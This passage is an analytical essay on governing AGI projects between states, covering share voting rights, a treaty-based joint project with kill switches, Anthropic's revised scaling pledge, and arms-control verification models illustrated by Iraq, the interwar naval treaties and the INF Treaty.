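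Owning shares would not necessarily bring much control. In Bostrom's illustration, class A shares carry one vote each, class B shares ten and class C shares a thousand. Anyone could buy class A shares, but classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with class C going to founders and other key parties. If 1 per cent of the shares were class C and the rest class A, class C holders would cast about 91 per cent of the votes. A government that owned a fifth of the company's shares, all of them class A, would cast less than 2 per cent. Bostrom would ideally spread votes widely as well, but company law does not require it.

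A rival that bought shares would see roughly what other investors see, mainly accounts and disclosed business risks. It would learn little about how the company trains its models or whether it works for the military. Even so, Bostrom notes that a public listing could reveal sensitive information to competitors. He mentions listing in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands to reduce disclosure requirements, but that would leave foreign shareholders with less evidence.

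His main protection against seizure is that many powerful people, including Americans, would lose money. He adds public pledges, treaties, and keeping data centres and model weights abroad. He also describes a remote kill switch, with cryptographic keys shared among several countries. American data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending signed messages, so a large group of countries could halt the project but no single country could. Each of these protections creates a security risk, because copies of the weights abroad give thieves more targets and a saboteur could capture the kill switch.

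Bostrom accepts that the American government would remain powerful. It can use the Defense Production Act to make companies disclose their capabilities and put government orders first. Its committee on foreign investment can limit what foreign shareholders own, vote on or see. He also thinks an AGI company might be easier to nationalise than an arms manufacturer, because it would earn enormous profits and employ few people.

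Classification is harder to prevent than seizure, because the US government could classify the work without taking anybody's shares. Foreigners can already invest in Lockheed Martin, but their shares do not entitle them to see its secret projects. Washington could treat an AGI company the same way and truthfully claim to have respected property rights. Foreign governments would still receive their dividends but would lose most of their access to information about the work.

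The company's directors and shareholders could amend its charter, so the holders of class C shares might largely decide whether it changes. Congress could also change the laws that govern the company. Bostrom prefers existing law to a new institution because so many people already depend on existing law, which is close to North and Weingast's reasoning. But Congress could pass a law about one company without unsettling property rights everywhere. Bostrom expects that rivals might continue their own projects even if they trusted American property law, since the US government could still restrict sales of the best AI systems.

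### A project governed by treaty

In *AGI and World Government* (2026), the research organisation Forethought doubts that a private project would stay private. It expects that a government would eventually step in, probably in haste and without foreign partners. Forethought would prefer governments to plan a joint project beforehand, modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built a global satellite communications network.

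Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how the United States and its allies divided votes in the interim agreements they signed in 1964. The United States started with 60.1 per cent and could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. For some of these, the requirement fell to another 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block them indefinitely.

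In return for this dominance, the United States promised to renegotiate later, and it did. The agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its vote at 40 per cent and began to move management away from COMSAT, a private company that the American government had established.

This is good evidence that a dominant state can honour a promise to give up control, but the circumstances were favourable. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the United States was giving up influence that would have become harder to defend anyway. Armed forces also had their own satellites. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to make such a trade if AGI increased its dominance over time, which is the case Fearon's problem concerns.

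The more detailed proposal in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders together 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that respect the project's limits, and the project would sell the remaining 23 per cent to new members, including companies.

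Members would accept oversight of any training run outside the project that exceeded 10²⁷ calculations. Non-members that wanted benefits would have to show that they had not exceeded this limit without permission. The draft does not give them similar information about the project, which would operate under very strict information security. A rival would therefore reveal more about its conduct than it learned about the project's.

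To restrain the host, Forethought would put half of the computing power outside the United States and give every founding member access to kill switches. If the technology allowed, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds agreed. These measures go further than Bostrom's, but American data centres would still have to run the models, so the protection would have to work on machines that American officials could seize. MacAskill and Hadshar left open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member that gained a decisive advantage.

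The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for amendments. Forethought's main proposal also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Companies could buy equity but not vote. If they bought all of the 23 per cent on sale, the United States would hold 52/77 of the remaining equity, or about 67.5 per cent. Without the founders' condition, it could then amend the treaty alone, unless the count included non-voting shares.

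### Promises to countries left outside

Forethought pays particular attention to outsiders because it thinks very rapid improvement in AI could turn the first AGI project into something like a world government. Countries outside the project that expected this might steal its model weights, cut corners on safety to catch up or attack its data centres. Forethought therefore argues that these countries need large benefits and credible reassurances that the project will not violate their sovereignty later.

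The argument gives a good reason to offer reassurance, but that reassurance is hard to make credible. As the project's advantage becomes more decisive, outsiders need its promise more and can do less if the project breaks it. The draft treaty offers them equity, access to some AI models and a commitment not to use AI against their sovereignty. Outsiders could check whether the money and the access had arrived, and benefits delivered before the project gains its advantage are worth more than promises about what comes after. But neither the money nor the access would restrain the project once it had that advantage.

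Kill switches might reassure rivals that the rules will hold, but only the founders would have them. Outsiders would have to hope that some founders would object to an abuse and be able to stop it. Officials in Beijing may not find this reassuring, because the founders are the United States and its partners. Sharing the switches more widely would make the promise more believable, but it would also let a hostile government help halt the project for its own reasons. Forethought proposes inviting China to join as a non-founding member but is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power.

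### A pledge that its author could change

Anthropic's safety policy shows why it matters who can amend a public commitment. In the original September 2023 version, the company accepted that it might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic removed the pledge on 24 February 2026.

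Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. Some safeguards that stronger models might need could be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if only the careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace.

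Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. The other is when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk, but it has not yet matched them. Like the conditional restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, these promises need reliable information about competitors to work. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough.

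Critics thought the harm from the change went beyond Anthropic's reputation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken a commitment and asked why any other company should make one. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund worry that competitors will use Anthropic as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also regret losing a strong signal, since a company that stopped work at great cost would have convinced more people of the danger than one that published a worrying report.

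Yet Williams and Freund came to see the revision more favourably. The old policy had a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not adopt equivalent ones. Many readers had treated the pledge as binding, and the company had not corrected them. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit it had reached a threshold. Williams and Freund conclude that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. That is a reasonable defence, though it also suggests the original pledge deserved less trust than it got.

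The procedure for changing the policy supports that reading. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, whereas the INF and Open Skies treaties required six months' notice of withdrawal and New START required three. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July. A competitor that had slowed down because of the pledge would have had no vote on its removal, even if it had read the full text, including the escape clause.

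### When rules cannot change

Anthropic had an obvious interest in loosening its own rules, but it was right that rules written in 2023 might not suit later systems. Language models were mostly chat programs then, but by 2026 they could use computers and carry out long tasks. The company came to regard fixed lists of safeguards for future models as "overly rigid".

Older institutions had similar trouble. Intelsat could not charge poor countries more than rich ones for the same service. When competitors forced prices down in rich countries, it had to cut them everywhere, and its member governments privatised it in 2001. In arms control, a fixed limit can also become unfair as technology changes. Perkovich argues that the parties may then have to adjust the military balance, because otherwise the disadvantaged side will want to cheat or leave. A treaty that nobody can amend may therefore end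 sooner than one with a workable amendment procedure.

If AI improves very quickly, even that procedure could be too slow. Bostrom compares the situation to a military campaign, which can't be run by issuing regulations and so depends on commanders' judgement. But the more an institution relies on its leaders' discretion, the less a rival can predict its actions from its published rules.

Forethought tries to keep the distribution of power fixed while leaving other matters open. It would fix each country's voting weight so that no country could gain votes by rapidly creating digital citizens. It admits that the weights could become badly disproportionate. The arrangement would be interim, and members would have to replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

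The draft treaty also lets the organisation change the limit of 10²⁷ calculations as algorithms improve. This is sensible, since a more efficient algorithm could make a smaller training run just as dangerous. But Forethought does not list the limit among the major decisions that need two-thirds of the votes. The United States could apparently raise it alone with its 52 per cent of the votes, and a government that had joined because of the limit could not stop it.

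## When inspection reveals too much

Inspections under an arms treaty make secret arming less attractive, because the inspectors could catch it. But they can also tempt the inspecting state to break the treaty, if what it learns would help it win a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman built their model to find out when an agreement can survive both temptations.

### The model

Two states, a host that can arm and a monitor that cannot, divide something worth 1 in every period, indefinitely. Each values a payoff in the next period at a fraction δ of the same payoff now.

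In each period the monitor either starts a conflict, which ends the game, or offers the host a share. The host decides whether to open itself to monitoring and then accepts or refuses the offer. Refusal also leads to conflict. A host that accepts can still try to arm, at a cost k, and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, everyone learns of it immediately and the host can demand much better terms from then on. If it fails, the monitor has some chance of detecting the attempt before the next period. That chance is higher if the host has let inspectors in than if the monitor has only satellites and spies.

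Coe and Vaynman treat invasions, air strikes, coup attempts, sanctions and arms races alike as conflict, because each is a costly way for the monitor to protect its relative power. Openness may help the monitor in any of these. For example, spies on the inspection team could recruit sources or pick out targets.

Without an agreement, the host tries to arm whenever it can, because an armed host gets better offers. It also stays closed, because openness would weaken it in a conflict, as Coe and Vaynman explain in an appendix. That reason would apply even to a host with nothing to hide. Staying closed doesn't conceal the arming, since the monitor already assumes the host will arm if it can.

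An agreement could spare both states the expense of arming and the harm of conflict. The monitor would offer the host a larger share, and the host would refrain from arming in order to keep it. If satellites and spies are likely enough to detect cheating, the host can stay closed. Otherwise it has to let the monitor see more.

### What an open agreement needs

An agreement with an open host is possible only if two inequalities hold. Coe and Vaynman's transparency requirement is that the host must prefer complying to arming in secret. In simplified notation:

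δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

Their security requirement is that the monitor must not prefer to exploit what it has learned:

1 + δM − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The last column of this table gives values for an illustrative example, which does not describe any real pair of states.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight of a payoff next period, relative to the same payoff now | 0.9 |
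| λ | Chance that one attempt to arm succeeds | 0.2 |
| k | Cost of one attempt | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that the monitor detects a failed attempt by an open host | varies |
| N | Value to the host of being newly armed | 9 |
| V | Value to the host of having no agreement | 2.5 |
| M | Value of conflict to the monitor while the host is open | 4.5 + aτ |
| P | Value left to the host after the monitor punishes it for cheating | 2.5 − aτ |
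| S | Total value minus what both states would have left after that punishment | 3 |
| 1/(1 − δ) | Total value of everything the two states share | 10 |

The right-hand side of the transparency requirement is the host's temptation to cheat. It equals the chance of success multiplied by how much better off the host would be if it succeeded than if it were punished, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what the host risks losing. An attempt ends the agreement if it succeeds, because everyone then knows about it, or if it fails and the monitor detects it. The monitor punishes cheating by either starting a conflict while the host is still open or returning to no agreement, whichever is better for the monitor.

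The security requirement sets a minimum that each state must receive from the agreement. The monitor must receive at least as much as it could get by attacking an open host, and the host at least as much as it could get by expelling the inspectors and then arming. The states have already divided the value of the current period. If the two minimums add up to more than the total value, no division will satisfy both states.

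### A worked example

In the example, the monitor and the host could share 10 units. Conflict with a closed host would leave the monitor with 4.5 and the host with 2.5, destroying the other 3. The monitor can't detect anything without the host's help, and it would start a conflict if there were no agreement. Openness shifts value in a conflict from the host to the monitor, and the amount shifted is *a* times the probability of detection.

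With these numbers, the transparency requirement becomes 0.54 + 2.16τ ≥ 1.07 + 0.18aτ. The security requirement becomes 8.37 + 0.9aτ ≤ 10.

| Value that full openness would shift (a) | Lowest detection probability that deters cheating | Highest that is safe | Is an agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | no limit | Yes |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.91 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.45 | Yes, within a narrow range |
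| 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | No |

The range disappears when a reaches about 4.6. The host could get about 3.7 by expelling the inspectors and arming, and the monitor could get 4.5 + aτ by attacking. Since they have only 10 to share, aτ can't exceed about 1.8. The lowest useful detection probability also rises with a, because a monitor that could gain more by attacking has to keep a larger share for itself, which leaves less to reward the host. (When a is 5, the host's conflict value would fall below zero at detection probabilities above 0.5, which the model does not allow, but both thresholds are lower than that.)

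Detection does not have to be very reliable to deter a host from arming. When a is 2 and the detection probability is at its minimum of 0.29, a host that kept trying to arm would succeed before the monitor caught it about 46 per cent of the time. It would still do as well or slightly better by complying. A government that insists on detecting every important violation in time, as the American standard requires, may therefore be asking for more than deterrence needs.

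The first row illustrates Coe and Vaynman's most surprising result. If openness gives the monitor no advantage in a conflict, an agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, and monitoring never has to be perfect. Suppose the host could arm very fast and the monitor could respond only slowly. With good enough inspections, the monitor would notice cheating at once and respond no more slowly than it would have without an agreement. It would have lost nothing by signing, and if the host complied, both would have saved the cost of arming. So the fear of cheating can't by itself explain why arms control is rare. States must also have some reason to refuse the inspections that would remove it.

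This result depends on the generous assumptions that inspections are free and never produce false alarms, and that both states know all the numbers in the table. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change the result qualitatively, but a higher rate would make agreements harder to sustain, because a host that complied might still be punished.

How much a host reveals to inspectors depends partly on the rule they are checking. Checking a ban on producing the explosive material for nuclear weapons would involve inspecting a few large plants. If the rule instead allowed states to make the material but not build it into weapons, inspectors might have to visit many military bases, because a state can do that work quickly and pass it off as testing conventional explosives. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, provided for close monitoring of reactors and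 centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives, since visits there could have helped the United States choose targets.

How much an inspection reveals also depends on the host's political system. If a free press already reports on the armed forces and civilian firms own the relevant plants, a foreign inspector will learn little that isn't already public. A government that hides the state of its economy or dissent in its army has much more to lose. A government that is open with its own public may therefore lose less by being open with its rivals.

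### Iraq's palaces

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its long-range missiles. The Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy the chemical, biological and missile stocks and to help the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) with the nuclear work.

Iraq fits the conditions under which the model predicts that satellites and spies will not be enough. It had owned chemical and biological weapons, had come close to building a nuclear one, and still had the experts. It hid the scale of its nuclear programme before the war and most of its biological programme for years afterwards. Outsiders learned of this only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel in 1995.

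By then, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, UNSCOM had found many inconsistencies in Iraq's declarations and was investigating how Iraq concealed things, instead of concentrating on suspected weapons sites. It identified four security services involved in the concealment. One of them, the Special Security Organization, also protected Saddam, who had formed it shortly after he became president in 1979, according to the Iraq Survey Group. To learn how Iraq hid weapons, inspectors therefore had to learn how Saddam's bodyguards worked. His palaces raised the same problem, because they were big enough to hide weapons work and he lived in them.

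Meanwhile, the United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown. Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. American newspapers reported in January 1999 that the United States had collected intelligence through UNSCOM.

Inspectors and Iraqi guards faced off at Special Republican Guard sites in March and June 1996. According to the Washington Institute, UNSCOM's head, Rolf Ekeus, then agreed with Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, that Iraq would let inspectors into every site and UNSCOM would respect Iraq's "legitimate" security concerns. Iraqi officials kept obstructing visits, often by declaring a site a "presidential area".

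Coe and Vaynman point out that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to palaces or to sites of the Special Security Organization. This is only limited evidence that Saddam was protecting himself, because the same organisation ran the concealment, and he would have blocked those visits to protect weapons too. Captured recordings of his meetings are better evidence. In them, he and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime from within.

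Coe and Vaynman reject the popular alternative explanation that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons, citing research that found no evidence for it and a good deal against it. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that he wanted both to protect his regime and to keep the option of rearming. The Iraq Survey Group, which investigated Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, concluded that the regime wanted to preserve its ability to rebuild its programmes while it sought relief from sanctions by appearing to cooperate. Coe and Vaynman claim that if openness had not endangered the regime, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse any inspection, however thorough. That seems too strong, since a government that planned to restart its programmes would have had another reason to refuse.

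Iraq also risked little by obstructing inspectors. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) describes how Iraqi officials would delay inspectors for an hour or two while others cleared a site, knowing that the worst result would be continued sanctions and very limited strikes.

By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes, and in 2003 it had no weapons of mass destruction. But senior American officials treated its refusals to open up to inspectors as evidence of guilt, which was the danger in Bohr's idea that willingness to open up is a sign of good faith. When the intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing these weapons, they relied almost entirely on presumption. The lack of direct evidence did not surprise them, because Iraq was good at hiding things. Some American analysts suggested that Saddam might be resisting partly for his own safety, but their view did not prevail.

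Iraq also departs from the model, in which both states know how much openness would endanger the host. Washington was largely unaware of how much the inspections frightened Saddam. If it had understood this, it would have had less reason to treat a locked palace as proof that he still had weapons, though it would still have lacked proof that he had disarmed.

Coe and Vaynman argue that enough inspectors could have settled the question, since the Iraq Survey Group later did so at modest cost during an insurgency. But the group began work after Saddam had lost power, when its access could no longer endanger his regime. Its work showed that inspectors with complete access could find the truth, which few people doubted, but it didn't show that a government in power would have granted that access.

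### Warships and aircraft between the wars

The negotiations of the 1920s and 1930s allow a better comparison, because the same governments discussed several kinds of weapon over the same years. They agreed in Washington in 1922 and in London in 1930 to limit large warships. They also discussed limits on armies and air forces, but never agreed on any.

Neither naval treaty provided for inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. A French delegate remarked that it was rather difficult to lay a keel without the world knowing. The British Admiralty thought inspectors were clearly unnecessary for counting ships or measuring guns. Spies could miss a ship slightly over the weight limit, but a small excess mattered little, and the Admiralty expected to notice a large one. The treaties held back competition in large warships until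 the mid-1930s, when political changes in Germany and Japan led those countries to abandon them.

Armies and air forces were much harder to watch. Germany could turn men of military age into soldiers, and conscription gave France a supply of trained mechanics for its air force in an emergency. Factories that made commercial aircraft could switch to making military ones. American officials ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended.

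Inspectors could have helped with disarmament between the wars. Allied officials had closely supervised Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and the British and French both thought this had worked. But Germany had lost a war and had no choice. British officials objected when they considered accepting the same supervision themselves. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials feared that inspections would teach Japan too much about the defences of the Philippines.

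The United States worried that inspections would reveal things Japan could use in a war, which is exactly the danger the model describes. Britain had a slightly different fear, that an ally would lose confidence in it. It had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to protect France against a German attack, and it did not want the French to discover how little the promise was worth. The model omits this danger because it has only two states and no allies, but an institution with many members could easily face it.

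Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the powers could have avoided inspections altogether by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, civilian and military. Such a ban would have been easy to check, but it would also have deprived every country of cars and lorries. This is an extreme example of how governments can sometimes make a rule easier to verify by giving up peaceful uses of a technology.

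### Predicting the trade-off from the technology

The model is of limited use to negotiators if the collapse of talks is the only sign that the trade-off is severe. They need signs they can check in advance. Vaynman and Volpe look for these in the technology itself. They measure how easily observers can tell its military versions from civilian ones (distinguishability) and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it (integration).

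Distinguishability depends on whether the military and civilian versions of a technology look different, whether engineers develop them differently, whether their owners deploy them differently, and how fast a state could convert one into the other. Inspecting a highly integrated technology can expose other secrets. If armed forces use similar equipment in many roles, inspecting one weapon may reveal the weaknesses of others. A widely used technology is also likely to be located near unrelated secrets. Inspectors at a civilian drone factory, for example, could learn how many military drones the country might build in a war, or how a rival firm makes its power systems.

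Combining the measures gives four predictions.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Few obstacles from the technology, as with long-range rockets after 1970 | Limits are possible if states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections, as with warships |
| Hard to distinguish | Limits are possible with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear technology | A "dead zone" where agreement is very unlikely, as with cyber weapons |

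Vaynman and Volpe test these predictions on 24 weapons technologies, which they divide into 29 episodes because some changed over time. They judge that 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one moderately supports it and five are neutral.

Anti-satellite weapons are among their most convincing cases. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could usually identify what each Soviet one was for. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty restricted weapons in orbit without providing for verification. During the 1970s spacecraft became more versatile, and one that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Armed forces and businesses also came to depend on satellites for many more purposes. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans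 could not find a way to prove it wasn't one. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that disclosing information through cooperative measures could create an unacceptable risk.

Bad relations do not explain this pattern well. The same two governments signed an agreement on long-range missiles in June 1979, during the first round of satellite talks, and accepted intrusive missile inspections in 1987, while the satellite talks were failing again.

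In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants. They did not mention any security risk beyond the civil nuclear programme, as the theory would predict for a technology with few other uses. They also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would reduce the Soviet incentive to attack. In this case, disclosure also gave the host some security.

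Long-range rockets became easier to limit between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, but Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both. Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos and the space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites, and the Americans stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman explain the same change by improvements in spy satellites. Either would have helped the United States detect cheating from a distance. The difference matters to designers because a monitor can pay for better satellites alone, but it needs the other side to build rockets that look unlike missiles.

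The 23 successes call for caution because Vaynman and Volpe classify the technologies and judge the results themselves, knowing how the negotiations turned out. They also count motor vehicles as strong support, although their summary records only that no agreement exists. Aircraft are a more serious problem. Vaynman and Volpe rate fixed-wing aircraft as easy to distinguish for the whole period since 1903, but British and American officials in the 1920s complained that military aviation was hard to separate from commercial aviation. A negotiator in 1921 who used those officials' judgement would have put aircraft in the dead zone. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe did limit combat aircraft, so the rating may be right for later decades, but a single rating for more than a century hides the change.

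Vaynman and Volpe predict that military AI will also fall in the dead zone. Any sign of a system's military purpose would probably be hidden in its code, and the same algorithms could reveal a great deal about other weapons and commercial products. They suggest that governments might do better to restrict what states do with AI, since rivals can observe actions more easily than capabilities. However, rivals could then respond only after the damage was done. Vaynman and Volpe deliberately hold monitoring capabilities constant in their theory, so their prediction applies when inspectors have to read the code to check compliance. It may not apply if inspectors could check in some other way.

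### The missing inspections for biological weapons

The dead zone contains one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe think it supports their theory anyway, because it has no verification system. Biology was a smaller industry when governments signed the Geneva Protocol in 1925, and that treaty restricted only the battlefield use of chemical and biological weapons, which is relatively easy to observe. The convention banned possession, and by then biotechnology was spreading through the civilian economy. Many dangerous agents are also microscopic and have peaceful uses.

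At first sight, the failed inspection protocol of 2001 fits the theory well. The American ambassador objected that a cheat could hide work at undeclared sites, which in the model's terms means the inspections would not have met the transparency requirement. The worry that they would expose proprietary information means they might still have revealed too much. In the worked example, when a is 5, a detection probability of 0.4 is both too low to deter cheating and too high to be safe.

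But chemical weapons make this explanation less satisfying. Vaynman and Volpe rate both chemical and biological technology as hard to distinguish, specialised in military use and widespread in civilian use. Yet they put biology in the dead zone and chemistry among the technologies that states can limit with intrusive inspections. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention set up such inspections, after chemical companies had pressed for limits on them to protect trade secrets. Something other than the ratings must explain why the outcomes differ.

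Military and civilian uses may be harder to tell apart in biology than in chemistry, and a rating of only "high" or "low" may be too crude to record the difference. A laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of a microbe from a tiny sample, while producing a militarily useful stock of nerve agent takes a good deal of equipment. Politics may also explain the protocol's rejection. The administration that rejected it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty a year later, a decision that had nothing to do with inspectors' access to trade secrets.

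### Who decides how much proof is enough

Coe and Vaynman note that the rivalries they study (Iraq, the interwar period and the Cold War) account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in some very expensive rivalries, but we can't conclude from this figure that it caused that much spending, because other explanations could account for some of the same failures.

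Some historians emphasise the wish for superiority. James Cameron argues that American beliefs about nuclear superiority influenced how willing the United States was to negotiate during the Cold War, and John Maurer finds that Washington favoured limits on the kinds of weapon in which the Soviet Union was ahead. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state that wants superiority should still want it as cheaply as possible, and could therefore accept a treaty that preserved its lead. This is true within the model, where the states can always divide the savings. In practice, the weaker state would have to sign a treaty confirming its inferiority, and each side might expect to win the race. Vaynman and Volpe observe that China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it has caught up with the United States, and a perfect inspection system would not change that.

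Egel and Vaynman (2021) argue in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that two states often fail to agree even when both would benefit, because they can't find a level of access that proves compliance and still protects their secrets. The two explanations can both be right, since the wish for superiority may keep some states from negotiating, while the trade-off between secrecy and proof of compliance may prevent agreement between states that want one.

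Domestic politics is harder to separate from the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman place Nancy Gallagher, who wrote *The Politics of Verification* (1999), among the scholars who see domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. Her 1997 article on the subject is subtitled "Why 'How Much?' Is Not Enough". If politics is the main obstacle, it matters who decides how much verification is enough. Officials who want a treaty may accept modest evidence, while opponents can always ask for more, so the result depends on whose consent the government needs.

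Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic arguments are bitter only because the trade-off is severe. If inspections revealed nothing sensitive, each government could accept enough of them to satisfy the other side's hawks. That would work for hawks who are sincerely worried about cheating, but not for those who oppose the treaty for other reasons and use verification as a respectable objection. Egel and Vaynman come close to conceding this when they warn that domestic pressure for more transparency than compliance requires may undermine an agreement.

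In the worked example, when a is 2, any detection probability between 0.29 and 0.91 would support an agreement. If a legislature insisted on 0.95, the host would refuse, because no safe inspection could meet that standard. The legislature's choice would have prevented the agreement, though an observer might conclude that the technology had made it impossible.

Politics also affects what a government counts as a dangerous secret. Soviet leaders had long feared that openness to Western audiences would make their own citizens doubt the system, but Egel and Vaynman note that this assessment changed in the mid-1980s. Coe and Vaynman add that political leaders came to believe the generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspectors would embarrass the military without weakening it much. American negotiators had also made their demands less intrusive by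 then, so it is hard to say how much the Soviet leaders' change of mind contributed to the subsequent agreement on missiles.

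## Limiting what inspectors can see

In March 1987, American negotiators proposed that inspectors be allowed to visit, at short notice, any site in either country where they suspected hidden missiles. The negotiators had dropped the proposal by December. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could visit only sites the two governments had listed, and even there the treaty restricted what they could measure and photograph.

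The United States cut back its inspection demands in August, partly because the proposed rule had changed. The March proposal would have let each side keep missiles carrying a total of 100 warheads, so an inspector who found a missile would have had to work out whether it was legal. In July Gorbachev accepted a complete ban, which meant that finding a single missile anywhere would prove a violation. U.S. officials gave this explanation in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*.

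The other reason was that Soviet inspectors would have had the same rights in America. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), prepared for the Senate, explains that the government weighed the benefits of searching suspect sites against the drawbacks of letting Soviet officials into sensitive facilities and private property, and concluded that something short of "anywhere, anytime" inspection served American interests better. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, said publicly that Moscow might use verification to acquire technology unrelated to the treaty. European governments that had agreed to host American missiles also had questions about inspections on their territory.

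Moscow had consistently rejected strict inspection before Gorbachev came to power, and the Los Angeles Times reported that his support for it apparently set off the American worries about espionage. This suggests that some of the American demands had been easy to make while nobody expected the Soviet Union to accept them. A State Department spokeswoman denied any softening, and her denial had some merit, because a total ban is easier to check. But the Soviet Union could still have hidden some existing missiles in a warehouse, and the abandoned inspections were the ones that might have found them.

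### What the gate at Votkinsk could show

In August the Americans also dropped a plan to station inspectors at missile factories, since a ban would close the factories anyway. In October Soviet negotiators disclosed how closely the SS-25, which the Votkinsk factory would go on assembling, resembled the banned SS-20. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Soviet side then revived the American idea and offered continuous monitoring at the factory gate.

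The procedure there relied mainly on size and weight. The plant had to declare any shipment large and heavy enough to contain an SS-20 or its longest stage. Inspectors weighed and measured vehicles as they left and let the small ones go. If a large vehicle supposedly carried something other than a missile, Soviet escorts had to show that it did. If it carried a missile, the inspectors measured the canister and could pass the whole railcar through an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which showed the length and diameter of the stages inside. The twenty-centimetre difference between the second stages was enough to identify the missile.

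Someone might still have put an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister and tampered with the measurements. The Federation of American Scientists notes that American inspectors could therefore pick a missile eight times a year and have its canister opened with the missile left inside. Soviet managers could not know in advance which missile the inspectors would pick.

X-ray images can show more than length, and the Soviet side worried about what the machine recorded. Negotiators had settled the right to take an image in 1987, but in February 1990 Soviet officials objected to CargoScan's operating procedures, its radiation safety and the storage of its magnetic tapes. The following month three missiles left the plant without a scan. American inspectors had one canister opened and checked the other two railcars by hand, and Secretary of State James Baker protested to Moscow. After five days of talks at the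 plant, experts from both sides agreed on changes to the procedures, and scanning began before the end of March.

Similar limits applied to photography. On ordinary inspections, only the host took pictures, at the inspectors' request, using an instant camera that made two prints of each. Each side kept one, so the host knew exactly which images had left the site.

The same confusion between missiles arose at bases that the Soviet Union was converting from the SS-20 to the SS-25. Inspectors could tell them apart because the SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 only one. *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, from the official history of the American inspection agency, describes how a team visited one base for each missile in the summer of 1989 and measured the neutrons coming through the sealed canisters. If a later reading differed from this benchmark by more than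 50 per cent, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Inspectors could also have one randomly chosen canister opened, whatever the readings were.

Three warheads should give off far more neutrons than one, so a measurement with a tolerance of 50 per cent could distinguish between them. The Americans also learned less about how the warhead worked than they would have from a more precise measurement. But the method depended on the Soviet Union having shown the team genuine missiles in 1989.

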